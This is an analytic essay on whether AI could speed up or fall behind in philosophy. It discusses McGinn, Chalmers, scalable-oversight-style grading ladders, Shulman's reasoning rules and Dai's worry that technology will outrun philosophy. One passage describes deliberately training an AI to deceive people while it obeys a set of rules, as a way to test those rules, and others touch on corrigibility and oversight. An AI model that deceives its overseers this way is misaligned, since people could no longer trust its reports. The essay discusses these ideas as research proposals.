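McGinn's *Problems in Philosophy* (1993) develops the evolutionary explanation into a theory of why philosophy is hard. He calls a question a "problem" for creatures that can in principle answer it, and a "mystery" for creatures that lack the mental equipment to do so, even though it concerns something just as natural. The same question can therefore be a problem for one species and a mystery for another. McGinn thinks consciousness, free will, the self, meaning and knowledge raise mysteries for us, and that they seem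 deep only because our minds are badly suited to them.

He imagines people who understand gaps between objects but cannot conceive of gaps inside them. They wonder how anyone can cut an object in two or squeeze it into a smaller space. If the only correct answer is that objects consist of atoms with space in between, these people will never find it. They will regard the question as a profound philosophical puzzle, though to us it is simple science.

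McGinn also guesses at what limits us. He suggests that we understand a subject when we can see how simple elements combine by rules into complex things, as atoms form objects and words form sentences. He thinks consciousness doesn't fit this pattern, because we can't see how any combination of neurons would produce an experience. On his account, reason evolved so that we could change our beliefs when circumstances changed. He finds it astonishing that it also gave us science, and doesn't see why we should expect it to give us philosophical knowledge.

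McGinn applies the theory mainly to questions about the mind, and he says that people could continue with conceptual analysis, ethics and politics even if it is true. He also accepts that a mind can be biased against a question and still answer it with difficulty. For example, a person born without the normal capacity for language might slowly learn a language by conscious reasoning. McGinn's case relies on dividing the mind into specialized parts, and Diana Pérez argues that it is inconclusive. His own concession also suggests this, since one part of the mind may be able to make up for the limits of another.

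Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of confusing being unable to grasp a theory intuitively with being unable to find it. They think his evidence concerns only intuitive grasp. He describes how our heads spin when we try to connect experience with the brain, but they might still spin after we had found the correct theory.

Quantum mechanics supports this objection. McGinn says in a note that it does not fit the pattern of elements and rules either. Yet physicists discovered it and use it to make very accurate predictions. He could reply that experiments led physicists to a theory they found baffling, while nothing similar would lead us to a theory of consciousness. But then his argument would depend on how remote the data are as well as on the limits of our minds.

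McGinn also asks what we would conclude if philosophers were still having the same disputes in a million years, long after the sciences had finished their work. We would probably decide that human minds could not settle them. He predicts that the disputes will last that long, and infers that we should accept his theory now. His argument is only as strong as this prediction, and anyone who expects philosophers to find better methods has no reason to accept the prediction.

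If McGinn is right, more human philosophers would not help solve the mysteries, but another kind of mind might solve them easily. He allows that even enhanced human brains might succeed. In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, an essay on his website, McGinn says that any conscious creature capable of thought has limits to what it can understand. A more intelligent being would therefore have mysteries of its own, though they might differ from ours.

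### How much intelligence is enough?

Van Inwagen (2009), in *Metaphysics*, reaches a similar conclusion without a theory of how the mind works. He asks us to pretend that IQ tests measure the abilities metaphysics requires. A species with an average IQ of 60 clearly could not solve its problems, and one with an average of 160 would have a better chance than we do. He then asks why the required level should be 90 or 95 rather than 130, 170 or 250. As Chalmers restates the argument, philosophers have made too little progress for us to be far above the required level, and it would be a coincidence if we were just barely at it, so the level is probably above ours.

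The answer depends heavily on the range we assume for the required average, and nobody knows which range to use. If the required average is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 250, the chance that it is no higher than our own average of 100 is 40/190, or about 21%. If the range is 60 to 120, the chance is 40/60, or about 67%. The lack of progress would lower both figures, since it is evidence against the lowest required averages.

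Chalmers thinks it would not be much of a coincidence if we were just barely intelligent enough to answer philosophical questions. In his view, we are already just barely able to do science and mathematics well, so the level required for a vast range of questions is close to our own. There may be a threshold of intelligence at which an extraordinarily wide range of questions gradually comes within reach. Computers are a rough parallel, since a machine with a few simple operations can compute whatever a more elaborate one can, given enough time and memory. Creatures who can write down their ideas and build on one another's work may have a similar advantage. Chalmers claims only that philosophical questions are not obviously more likely to fall outside that range than inside it.

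More people and more time could make up for limited ability if Chalmers's threshold exists and covers philosophy, but not if van Inwagen is right. The evidence doesn't clearly favor either view. If we were just below the threshold, we might expect the most capable philosophers to have begun to agree, but Chalmers says they haven't. If we had passed it, we would expect slow progress, and philosophers have made some, though mostly on the smaller questions.

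### What an ideal reasoner could know

Better reasoners can help only if reasoning can reach the answers. In *Constructing the World*, Chalmers argues that it can. His scrutability thesis is, roughly, that someone who knew all the fundamental empirical truths and reasoned perfectly could work out every other truth, including every philosophical truth, without further evidence. The fundamental empirical truths describe the world's most basic natural properties and laws. Chalmers thinks consciousness may be one of those properties, so he isn't assuming that physics alone would be enough.

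Chalmers says that if the thesis is true, a failure to agree has one of four causes: there is no truth to know, a verbal dispute is hiding an agreement, people don't know some relevant fundamental truths, or their reasoning is not ideal. He thinks many of the hardest philosophical questions are hard because our reasoning is not ideal, and better reasoners would help most with these. However, an ideal reasoner has unlimited time and memory, and no real reasoner does. For example, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but no computer has worked out the answer.

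If the thesis is false, even perfect reasoning from all the fundamental empirical truths might not settle every philosophical question. Chalmers considers adding some philosophical truths to the starting point, such as basic principles about what matters or what exists. The rest might then follow, but even an ideal reasoner might be unable to know the added principles. Suppose one ideal reasoner thinks only well-being matters, another thinks fairness matters too, and no fact about the world favors either view. They might never agree, and making them more intelligent would not help. Chalmers accepts that if the thesis fails in this way, we should not expect a community of ideal reasoners to converge on the truth.

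Chalmers thinks it is still an open question, and itself a big one, whether humans can answer the big questions of philosophy. He recommends that philosophers work on the assumption that they can, perhaps with new methods and one or two conceptual revolutions. In the same paper, which appeared in print in 2015, he also considers what could happen if McGinn and van Inwagen are right and humans can't. We might raise our own intelligence, or build artificial beings more intelligent than we are, who could then build others more intelligent than themselves. He suggests that this process might lead to "creatures who could finally answer the big philosophical questions". He does not say whether we would understand their answers. As Vlerick and Boudry point out, people can possess a true theory without being able to grasp it. We might then have to accept the answers on these beings' word, and many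 philosophers are reluctant to defer even to human experts.

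## The case that AI will speed philosophy up

Chalmers imagines artificial minds, far more intelligent than we are, that could answer the big questions. In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros defend the more modest hope that AI will help human philosophers with the work they already do.

### A tool like writing

Clay and Ontiveros ask readers to imagine that every book, article and notebook has vanished. Philosophy would be much worse off, because writing freed philosophers from relying on memory and let them learn from people they could never meet. They think AI could matter to philosophy about as much as writing has.

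They describe six kinds of tool. The most mundane, a recommendation tool, would suggest relevant papers and objections while a philosopher was drafting. A synthesis tool would summarise a literature and keep encyclopedias up to date. A systematizing tool would record how philosophical claims bear on one another, so that someone with a theory of language could see what it implies for ethics. A simulation tool would answer questions like "What would Philippa Foot say about this?", and a formalizing tool would translate ordinary arguments into logic. A reasoning tool would take thousands of claims about, say, consciousness and work out which are consistent and what follows from them. A philosopher might learn from it that her argument uses a word in two senses.

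Their argument that these tools would bring progress goes roughly like this:

1. Philosophers with the tools would be much better at finding literature, alternatives to their views and errors in their reasoning, and at producing new ideas, questions and arguments.
2. Philosophers who are better at these tasks are more likely to reach true views, or at least to get further towards them.
3. Philosophy progresses when philosophers reach more true views or get further towards them.
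4. So philosophy would probably progress much more with the tools than without them.

Clay and Ontiveros think the second premise is hard to deny, because an error in reasoning is, more or less, something that leads people to false conclusions. They take the third premise from Lewis Ross and say other definitions of progress would also work.

But the tools would help every side of a dispute, so they might not bring agreement. A physicalist could use a systematizing tool to see how the zombie argument threatens her view, and then to find every reply to it. More than two thousand years of writing have given philosophers better arguments, finer distinctions and new positions, but not agreement on the big questions. If AI does for philosophy what writing did, we might get much more of the progress that Chalmers already grants, but little of the kind he finds missing.

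Clay and Ontiveros hope that tools connected to one another would also bring agreement. For example, a system linked to PhilPapers could cover the cosmological argument, which infers that God exists from the fact that the universe does. It could show each user which versions of the argument the profession considers best, which arguments best support their premises, and what other justifications the AI has discovered. They say that able, unbiased philosophers who communicate well are more likely to be right when they agree. That is plausible, but Smith distrusts agreement among philosophers because they may be biased, and better communication wouldn't necessarily cure a bias that most of them share.

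Clay and Ontiveros wrote in 2023, when GPT-4 was new. They gave recommendation, synthesis and systematizing tools a good chance of arriving within a decade, but were confident only that formalizing and reasoning tools had a good chance of arriving by 2100. The 2100 date already looks too cautious, since language models have become much better at working with formal systems.

They also argue that philosophers should help build the tools. If a tool marks one claim as supporting another, someone has to judge whether it does. Philosophers could also design the institutions around the tools. For instance, they might submit sets of premises and rules of inference to a shared system and review one another's submissions as they now review papers. Someone also has to work out when we should believe a system whose reasoning nobody can fully inspect.

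The duty rests on the principle that when an action would do a great deal of good, we should put in effort in proportion to that good, unless the drawbacks are too great. Clay and Ontiveros think philosophical truths do a great deal of good because they spread to other fields, the public and sometimes governments. The duty falls on the profession, as the duty to study ethics does, so not every philosopher has to work on AI. It also applies only when a philosopher should be doing philosophy at all, so someone who has to take their partner to hospital is excused. The argument is reasonable if the tools lead to truth. Clay and Ontiveros acknowledge that philosophers have sometimes spread falsehoods, and good tools could help spread falsehoods too.

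### Could AI find the answers itself?

Clay and Ontiveros set aside AI that does philosophy on its own. Matthew Adelstein, under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog, considers it in *Can AI do philosophy?* (July 2026), which he wrote as a visiting scholar at Forethought, an organisation that studies rapid AI progress. He estimates "maybe 60% odds" that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. The figure is his personal judgement rather than a calculation, and he doesn't say when such AI might exist. He is more confident that AI could at least get closer to the right answers than humans do.

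Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. That would be a terrible idea if the systems were bad at moral philosophy.

Bentham's Bulldog gives three reasons for optimism. One is that philosophers don't need a laboratory. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box, or take both the box and the thousand dollars beside it. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the box if it expected you to take only the box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. No experiment will tell you which to choose. AI research in biology may have to wait for cells to grow, but AI research on Newcomb's problem would not have to wait for experiments. As he says, this shows that progress could be quick if AI can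 do philosophy, but it doesn't show that AI can do philosophy.

His next reason is that humans know many things they cannot check. We know that stars continue to exist after they move out of the visible universe, and that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with false signs of age. He thinks philosophers also know some less obvious things, such as that logical positivism is false. (Logical positivists held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or testable by observation.) Evolution made our ancestors intelligent, and the ability to do philosophy came with that, though evolution did not select them for getting such questions right. Since AI developers can aim more directly at clear thinking, he expects them to do better than evolution did.

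The examples support a weaker conclusion than he needs. We are sure about the distant stars because our theories of physics have been well tested by observation. The rejection of logical positivism is a better example, but it is a negative result of the sort even van Inwagen allows. If humans had found positive answers to the big questions without being selected for it, we would have good reason to expect AI to find them too. But humans have mostly ruled theories out, so the analogy mainly suggests that AI could rule out more of them.

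Bentham's Bulldog considers whether humans know some of these things only because they are conscious; perhaps nobody could see that pain is bad without having felt it. He replies that AI systems pick up many human intuitions by learning from human writing, and that current models already classify pointless agony as bad. If that isn't enough, he says, we should build conscious AI to do the moral thinking.

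His last reason is that a world with superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, would have a huge amount of labor to put into designing better ways of doing philosophy. We may not be able to think of a reliable method today, but billions of hours of superhuman work might produce one. He acknowledges that we might already need to be able to answer unverifiable questions to recognise a good method. James Tillman's November 2026 essay for Forethought, about AI systems that keep improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they ever did in training, gives some support to this worry. Tillman expects this to work best where partial progress is easy to recognise, as in mathematics, and to spread to other subjects as AI gets better at noticing small differences in quality.

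Bentham's Bulldog thinks philosophical ability might also come automatically with superintelligence, as it came to humans with general intelligence. But he admits that better reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more coherent. Reflective equilibrium has the same problem, since a system that starts from the wrong judgements can reach a stable set of wrong views.

### Philosophers grade AI, then AI grades AI

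Developers therefore need some way to train AI to do philosophy well when they can't check its answers. One proposal in the essay, the "escalating ladder", begins with human philosophers:

1. Philosophers grade the philosophical work of AI systems. They grade the quality of the reasoning, whether or not they accept the conclusions.
2. Developers use the grades to train a system that is somewhat better than most human philosophers, but not so much better that they can't judge it.
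3. That system grades the next generation, and developers train on its grades.
4. Each generation then grades its successor in the same way.

The proposal resembles scalable oversight, a family of methods for judging AI work that people cannot judge unaided, often with help from other AI systems. It relies on people often being able to recognise better work than they can produce. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of Derek Parfit, one of the most admired moral philosophers of the last century. It is much easier to see that his philosophy is very good than to write philosophy as good.

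Small losses could build up over many generations. Suppose each generation passes on 95% of the philosophers' standard of good reasoning and replaces the rest with, say, a preference for confident prose. After ten generations, about 60% of the original standard would remain (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). To keep 90%, each generation would have to pass on about 99%.

This calculation assumes that no generation restores what an earlier one lost. Random grading errors might partly cancel out, but a preference for confident prose would not, because each generation trained on it would tend to pass it on. The systems would also be getting more capable, so people might see increasingly impressive arguments and not notice that the standard had changed. Philosophers could regrade a sample of the later work by the original standard, but only as long as they could follow the work.

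Finnveden's *Project ideas* raises a similar worry about society as a whole. If people's ways of forming beliefs become bad enough, people may lose the judgement needed to notice and switch to better ones. He thinks this is especially likely on questions with few objective standards of correctness, including ethical ones. When a badly designed bridge falls down, engineers look for their mistake, but a bad theory of justice doesn't fail as quickly or clearly.

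Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought's podcast, doubts that repeated self-evaluation works well enough for the proposal to succeed. They also discussed whether we could tell that an AI system was superhuman at philosophy, which would require evaluating work beyond our own level.

Recognising good philosophy may be harder than the Parfit example suggests. A mathematician can check a proof she could never have found, because she can see whether each small step follows. A reader can check the steps of a philosophical argument in the same way, but the dispute is usually about the premises. Philosophers who admire Parfit often think he is wrong, and recognising his ability doesn't tell them which of his conclusions to believe.

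This matters because the graders are supposed to reward ability rather than agreement, which is sensible, since rewarding agreement would only train AI to repeat their own opinions. But according to Chalmers, the most able human philosophers disagree about as much as the others do. If the same is true of AI, ten rounds of grading could produce a brilliant Kantian system and a brilliant utilitarian one, with no grounds for preferring either. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that this could happen, but hopes that at some level of ability the truth of some moral theories becomes clear, just as anyone who knows enough biology can see that evolution is true. But biologists also had physical evidence for evolution, from fossils and later from DNA.

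### Rules that work where we can check

Bentham's Bulldog thinks a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman is arguably more promising. In Bentham's Bulldog's version, developers train several superintelligent systems to reason by different rules. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, and another might prefer simple general principles. Developers then test all of them on verifiable questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. Finally, people ask the most successful systems the unverifiable questions and trust the answers, perhaps combining those of the best few.

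In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman himself focuses more on rules of good reasoning than on the AI systems. Developers would write these rules in ordinary language and train AI to follow them. One rule might be to ask whether you would judge a piece of evidence differently if it helped the other political party. Developers could then measure which rules lead to more correct answers. They should choose a small, simple set, because a long enough list of rules could contain all the answers. As a further test, they could train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and reject any set that let it succeed.

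Shulman points out that a change of rules has already made a large difference in science. He says perhaps half of the results published in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat the study. Some journals now offer Registered Reports, in which they accept or reject a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. Researchers then can't search their data for something publishable and pretend they were looking for it all along. Shulman says these studies replicate about as well as they should.

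Before trusting the rules on philosophy, Shulman would try them on questions that were once just as hard to settle. One test is whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1900 could have predicted quantum mechanics. He admits that there can't be many such tests, because we have only one history and its events are connected. A system that learns the right answer about quantum mechanics, for example, has also learned something about whether nuclear weapons are possible.

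A bad set of rules could score best by luck if there are few independent tests. Suppose developers try 1,000 sets of rules on ten yes-or-no questions, and every set is no better than tossing a coin. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so we should expect about one perfect score. Developers can reduce this risk by testing fewer sets, or by using the many independent questions in areas like mathematics, though those questions are less like philosophical ones.

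The main problem is that two sets of rules can do equally well on everything we can check and still disagree about ethics, and more tests wouldn't solve it. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing one. One system accepts our strong intuition that this would be wrong, and another rejects the intuition because it conflicts with a simple principle. The two might still make identical predictions about what the surgeon will do, who will survive and how the public will react. Success at forecasting helps us judge how far to trust intuitions about elections, but it's not obvious that it helps with intuitions about killing.

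Shulman's historical examples are easier cases. Defenders of the divine right of kings claimed that God had given monarchs a mandate. People who wanted to keep women out of a profession argued that women didn't want to enter it, but if that were true, there would have been no need to exclude them. Moral arguments often depend on bad reasoning of this kind, and a system that was excellent at factual questions would expose it. I expect the proposal to help a great deal with such disputes, but much less with the surgeon case, where nobody is mistaken about the facts.

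Bentham's Bulldog agrees that reasoning well may not be enough without the right starting intuitions. He hopes that superintelligence would at least lack some human biases, such as our failure to care more about a problem when it affects more people. He also says that if this proposal can't assure us that AI is good at philosophy, it is hard to see what could. This doesn't show that the proposal works, even if it is true. Developers could supplement the proposal with unverifiable questions whose answers we are already sure of, such as whether pointless agony is bad. The results would then depend on which answers we were sure of, and we probably aren't sure of the ones we most want to know.

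Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has also questioned Shulman's idea. Shulman told him in an online exchange that AI would let people use the self-correcting methods of science with far fewer resources and on every kind of question, including philosophical ones. He expected this to bring strong convergence. Dai replied that we understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that people seem to make progress in the two by different methods. He would find it suspicious if the same AI methods worked equally well for both. He added that he hadn't seen Shulman's ideas in enough detail to judge them, and that many new ideas in this area fail.

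Another participant suggested that science and philosophy both require only intelligence and careful thinking. Dai answered that cryptographers need plenty of both to survive in their field, yet most of them are not particularly good philosophers. He suspects that philosophers also need good philosophical intuitions, though he says he has little idea what those consist of. He bases this only on his impression of people he has known, but if he is right, selecting AI for success in science could miss the intuitions that philosophy needs. In a June 2026 interview for Forethought, he and Moorhouse discussed whether we must understand how philosophy works before we can trust AI's answers.

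AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* tries to provide part of that understanding. It treats philosophical reasoning as dividing a subject into a few high-level concepts that cover it well and can support accurate predictions. If someone could turn this into a precise procedure, developers would have a definite training target. However, the definition suits the philosophy of science better than ethics, since it's unclear what prediction would show whether the surgeon's action was wrong.

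### When different systems agree

If no single method is reliable enough, we could use several. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several AI systems and trusting them where they converge. He thinks similar answers from very different methods would be evidence that the answers were true.

Agreement among AI systems is stronger evidence when the systems are more independent. Suppose five systems answer a yes-or-no question, each has a 70% chance of being right, and we have no other reason to favor either answer. If their errors are independent and all five agree, the chance that they are right is about 99%. If all five copied the same source, the chance is still 70%.

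Real systems would probably be somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all five systems repeat an answer from a shared source, which is right 70% of the time, and a 50% chance that they answer independently. If they agree, the chance that they are right is about 74%, since in most cases of agreement they copied. We would therefore learn very little from their agreement.

Developers train language models on much of the same writing, so if most philosophers in that writing make the same mistake, every model may learn it. Bentham's Bulldog reassured readers that AI will pick up human intuitions from human writing. But if every system picks up the same intuitions, their agreement may reflect only what was in the writing. Giving the systems different rules of reasoning would help a little, though they would all apply those rules to intuitions from the same source.

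Shulman has a better model of convergence. Scientists of many religions agree about when the dinosaurs lived, although their religions tell different creation stories. He expects AI systems built by rival parties and countries to agree in the same way if their developers train them to predict accurately. That is plausible for questions about dinosaurs, because everyone can examine the same fossils, and a system that gets the facts wrong will make bad predictions. But systems trained to predict what people will say about lying could all be very accurate and still give us no independent evidence about whether lying is wrong.

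Agreement between AI systems would sometimes be stronger evidence than this. If several systems all gave an answer that hardly anyone in their training data accepted, they probably wouldn't have copied it. The evidence would be stronger still if the systems had learned from different bodies of writing, or had started with opposite views and come to agree because of an argument that we could examine too. Even then, we would want to know that their developers hadn't all trained them to find the same sort of argument persuasive.

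### Proofs

Proofs are one part of philosophy where we can check some of the work directly. The writer Michael Dickens argued in 2026 that AI will probably be worse at philosophy than at more measurable skills, because we don't know how to train it in philosophy or tell whether the training worked. He makes an exception for proofs. He thinks they have been important in moral philosophy, and that AI could search through possible proofs much faster than people.

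A well-known argument of Parfit's about population shows how such results work. It starts with 100 people, each with a well-being of 10. Adding 100 more people with a well-being of 1, whose lives are barely worth living, harms nobody, so the result seems no worse. A population in which all 200 people have a well-being of 6 seems better than this one, because the total is higher (1,200 instead of 1,100) and there is no inequality. It follows that 200 people at 6 are better than 100 people at 10. If we repeat the two steps often enough, we have to say that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than the original 100 people.

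Most people find this very hard to accept. To avoid it, we have to say that adding the extra people made things worse, that the more equal population with the higher total was not better, or that "better than" doesn't carry over from one step to the next. Gustaf Arrhenius proved in 2000 that no ranking of populations can satisfy every condition on a certain list of similarly plausible ones. As Dickens says, such a proof shows that we have to give up one of the conditions, but not which one.

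AI that found many such proofs could therefore make premises harder to deny. Opponents could still reject a premise, but they would know exactly what else they had to reject. A computer can also check whether a fully formal proof is valid, so developers could train AI to find these proofs without relying on philosophers' opinions. The results would mostly be negative, like Lewis's theorem about conditionals.

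Dickens tested the idea by asking Claude, Anthropic's language model, for new impossibility proofs in three separate sessions. One result was that we can't escape Arrhenius's theorem by being uncertain which moral theory is true, which Dickens found somewhat interesting but obvious. Another was about combining concern for total welfare with concern for the people who have the worst complaints, which he found uninteresting because the result followed entirely from the definition of a complaint. The last was about how a well-behaved AI should act, and turned out to be a trivial case of a theorem that Amartya Sen published in 1970. Dickens checked the proofs only briefly, and he describes the test as a quick attempt that more work could improve on.

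One reader who examined the first proof more closely found that it introduced an axiom it never used. The reader had also found language models surprisingly bad at formal philosophy in general, given how good they had become at mathematics. The reader thought this might be because the models learn from writing that contains little bad mathematics but a lot of bad philosophy.

Dickens proposes having many copies of a model write dozens of proofs, and using another copy to select the most interesting. A computer can throw out the invalid proofs, but seeing which of the others show us something new takes philosophical judgement. Dickens calls this the hard part of the test, and for now he would leave it to human judges.

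## The case that technology will outrun philosophy

If AI improves fastest at work that a computer can check, such as Dickens's proofs, technology could advance much faster than philosophy. Wei Dai argues in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) that this would be dangerous, because a good long-run future depends on getting many philosophical questions right and people find those questions very hard.

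Dai fears that AI could put technology far ahead of philosophy. The gap would be larger than if the people of 1960, with their hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles, had held the philosophical views of 1460, when hardly anyone in Europe defended religious toleration. AI could give people powers that they can use only once, such as fixing one set of values permanently, and he worries that some would do so just to show loyalty to their religion or ideology.

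### Five ways it could go well

Dai first thought of three ways in which AI could go well in this respect, assuming that nothing else goes wrong with it. Other people suggested two more, which made him slightly more optimistic. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* lists all five, and each makes a heavy demand:

1. People solve the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into AI. They would have to settle in a few years what philosophers have argued about for centuries.
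2. People solve metaphilosophy, which for Dai means understanding philosophical reasoning as well as we understand mathematical reasoning. They program this into AI, which then solves the problems itself. Nobody has such an understanding yet.
3. AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or consults simulations of them. The human examples would have to be good enough to learn from, and the simulated people would have to go on reasoning well for as long as the problems took.
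4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives but before people colonise space, and humanity spends thousands or millions of years on philosophy (the "long reflection"). Nobody could break the agreement.
5. AI systems are corrigible, meaning that they accept correction and help their users stay in control. Some users care about philosophy, and their AIs keep them safe and get them a fair share of the universe until they find the answers. Enough users would have to care, and philosophical ignorance would have to cause no disaster in the meantime.

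Dai thinks that competition, poor coordination and human weaknesses make it hard to reach any of these outcomes without something going wrong. But only one of them has to work. If each had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 67%. Dai's pessimism therefore depends on causes that would make several fail together. A race between companies could plausibly do this, because it would leave too little time to solve the problems in advance, tempt someone to break any agreement to stop, and push companies to sell AI that does whatever its users want, including users with no interest in philosophy.

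The commenter Shmi objected that lists like this usually reflect a lack of imagination, and the list's growth from three items to five gives the objection some support. Dai replied that if people work on a problem for some time and every approach they think of looks hard, that is evidence that the problem is hard. Shmi agreed, but pointed out that physicists once got around a difficulty without removing it. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, has a mathematical flaw that led Soviet physicists to reject the whole approach for years. Other physicists found ways to calculate with it anyway, and it became the most precise theory in physics. Perhaps people can also handle AI well without resolving every philosophical difficulty. But physicists knew the theory worked because its predictions matched their measurements, and philosophers can seldom test their ideas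 this way.

Another commenter, William_S, asked whether a "pretty good" future requires so much philosophy. Dai conceded a significant chance that it doesn't, but didn't want to rely on that. William_S then accepted that we should put more effort into philosophy because we risk losing a lot of value, but not that we are doomed without it. This weaker conclusion is much easier to defend, and it is enough to make the speed of philosophical progress important.

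### Why Dai expects a lag

Dai's main reason is the one he gave Shulman, that people understand science much better than philosophy. His evidence is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical idealisation of learning from observation. The ideal learner starts with every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, and gives each a weight that halves with every extra binary digit of length, so a program of 10 digits gets 32 times the weight of a program of 15. After each new observation, the learner discards the programs that predicted it wrongly and uses the rest to predict the next one, in proportion to their weights. No real computer can do this, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever finish running. But it gives a fairly exact account of ideal prediction, as formal logic does of mathematical proof. Dai knows of nothing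 similar for philosophy, and he challenges anyone who thinks philosophy is a science to produce it.

*Philosophy as meta problem solving* argues that because philosophy is extremely slow, people have done well to use it to find faster methods instead of answering questions one by one. They used philosophy to work out how to do science, and then did the science. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, also from 2019, Dai compares philosophy to an endless debate in which every argument meets a counterargument. He suggests that this may be what to expect from a method general enough to use on any problem.

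An obvious next step would be to find a faster way of doing philosophy, but that means solving metaphilosophy, which is itself a philosophical problem. AI Impacts describes the lack of a workable definition of philosophy as the main obstacle to automating it and to building a larger field that would attract funding. If people have made little progress on metaphilosophy by the time AI reaches human level, Dai expects AI to help little with it, especially compared with how much it will help technology.

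Rohin Shah, who wrote an AI safety newsletter at the time, questioned this reasoning. He said that if metaphilosophy is too hard for AI, that is no reason to work on it now, and he saw no argument for the claim that AI can't help because people have neglected the subject. Dai replied that the obvious way to speed up philosophy with AI is to train it on what human philosophers do. He considers that risky because, without a good theory of philosophical reasoning, we couldn't tell whether the AI was helping or misleading us. Until someone finds a better way, people must either take that risk or let technology get further ahead of philosophy.

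Technical work carries fewer risks of this kind because experiments reveal many mistakes. An AI that decided that 2 + 2 = 5 would soon start failing at its tasks, while one with a false theory of what is morally good could succeed at all of them. Even Bentham's Bulldog, who is fairly optimistic about AI philosophy, calls the lack of verifiable answers the biggest part of the challenge.

Shah suggested that philosophy might have an advantage in AI training, because experiments are slow and produce little data, while a lot of philosophical writing is already on the internet. Dai guessed that there are at least ten times as many scientific and engineering papers as philosophical ones, and added that even a few experiments provide a check that philosophers don't have. Shah accepted this for AI trained directly on each subject. But he thought AI might have to build on human reasoning instead,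 in which case he saw no reason to expect technology to gain more than philosophy.

Commercial incentives are another reason to expect philosophy to lag. Wei Dai thinks developers may neglect philosophical ability because customers will pay more for technical ability. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he also complains that the vast majority of people play status games instead of trying to work out what they should value through careful philosophical reasoning. If he is right, an AI company could earn more from moral advice that makes its customers look good than from correct advice.

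Shah's answer about money was that people already put more effort into technology than into philosophy, so AI would only continue the status quo. He also separated two claims that he thought he had once confused: that technology advances faster than philosophy, and that AI makes the gap grow faster than it otherwise would.

Whether AI widens the gap between technology and philosophy depends on how we measure it. Suppose that without AI, technology would advance by two units a year and philosophy by one, and that AI makes both ten times faster. The gap then grows by ten units a year instead of one. But when any particular invention arrives, philosophy will have advanced exactly as far as it would have without AI. By that measure, AI makes things worse only if it speeds up philosophy less than technology. That could easily happen even if AI were equally good at both, because voters, judges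 and politicians would still need time to read the arguments and change their minds.

### Could AI automate both together?

Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy is not a special case among disciplines suggests a more hopeful answer. He holds that its methods overlap heavily with those of the sciences. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, infers from this that if we can build AI that automates the sciences, we can also build AI that automates philosophy. Williamson also thinks philosophy advances through the small contributions of thousands of researchers, and many copies of an AI could make such contributions at the same time.

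This doesn't follow as easily as it seems to. Williamson holds that philosophy differs from the sciences no more than the sciences differ from one another, but the sciences differ a lot in how easy they are to automate. A computer can check a formal proof in seconds, but a biologist studying ageing may have to wait years for mice to grow old. So philosophy could be an ordinary science and still be one of the last that AI learns to do well. Many copies of an AI would also help much less if they couldn't rely on one another's results, and philosophers often can't. The post concludes, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson.

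Shah had a different reason to expect the two to advance together. He thought developers were producing AI by a process similar to the one that produced humans, so AI would probably have a similar mix of abilities. The gap might even shrink, because humans are only just capable of philosophy, which leaves more room for improvement. He called the intuitions behind this "extremely fragile and probably wrong". Dai agreed that AI might become good at philosophy for the same reasons that humans did, whatever those are. But if people count on this and it turns out to be false, they will find out only once AI has reached human level, and they may then have little time to try anything else.

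Another critic asked Dai whether he expected robots to do laundry and wash dishes before AI could match an average philosophy graduate student at Harvard. If he doesn't, his worry can't be that AI will lack ordinary philosophical skill. The critic also argued that people would notice if an AI was bad at philosophy and would refuse to hand power to it, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. This argument is convincing for an obviously incompetent AI, but less so for one that writes like an excellent philosopher and is wrong, because philosophers can't agree on which of their own excellent colleagues are wrong.

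The argument about money also has a reply, which is that companies would have a reason to pay for answers to philosophical questions if those questions began to delay science or technology. Suppose a company sells AI agents that bargain for their owners. It needs to know when an agent should give in to a threat, which is partly a question about rational choice. If its agents follow a bad theory, their owners lose money and buy from someone else.

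This incentive is much weaker when the mistake harms someone else. If a company wrongly assumes that its AI systems feel nothing, the systems may suffer, but the company saves money. A bottleneck would therefore probably advance the theory of bargaining more than the ethics of creating new minds. Even there, the company would be paying for agents that get good deals, and a theory that helps agents do so might still be a bad account of rational choice.

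### A tree too large to read

Suppose AI does become useful in philosophy, as a corrigible assistant with no philosophical agenda of its own. People could ask it about free will and get a complete map of the possible views, the most serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. A human philosopher may need a whole career to fill in a small part of such a map, and others can't fully trust the result because people make errors. AI could complete the map much faster and with fewer mistakes.

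Dai accepts that this would have advantages, but he points out how fast a tree of arguments grows. If every argument has three serious objections and every objection has three serious replies, the tree contains 88,573 arguments after 10 rounds. Reading them at one minute each would take about 37 forty-hour weeks. After 15 rounds, the tree contains more than 21 million arguments, which would take about 180 working years to read. Nobody knows how many rounds a given problem needs.

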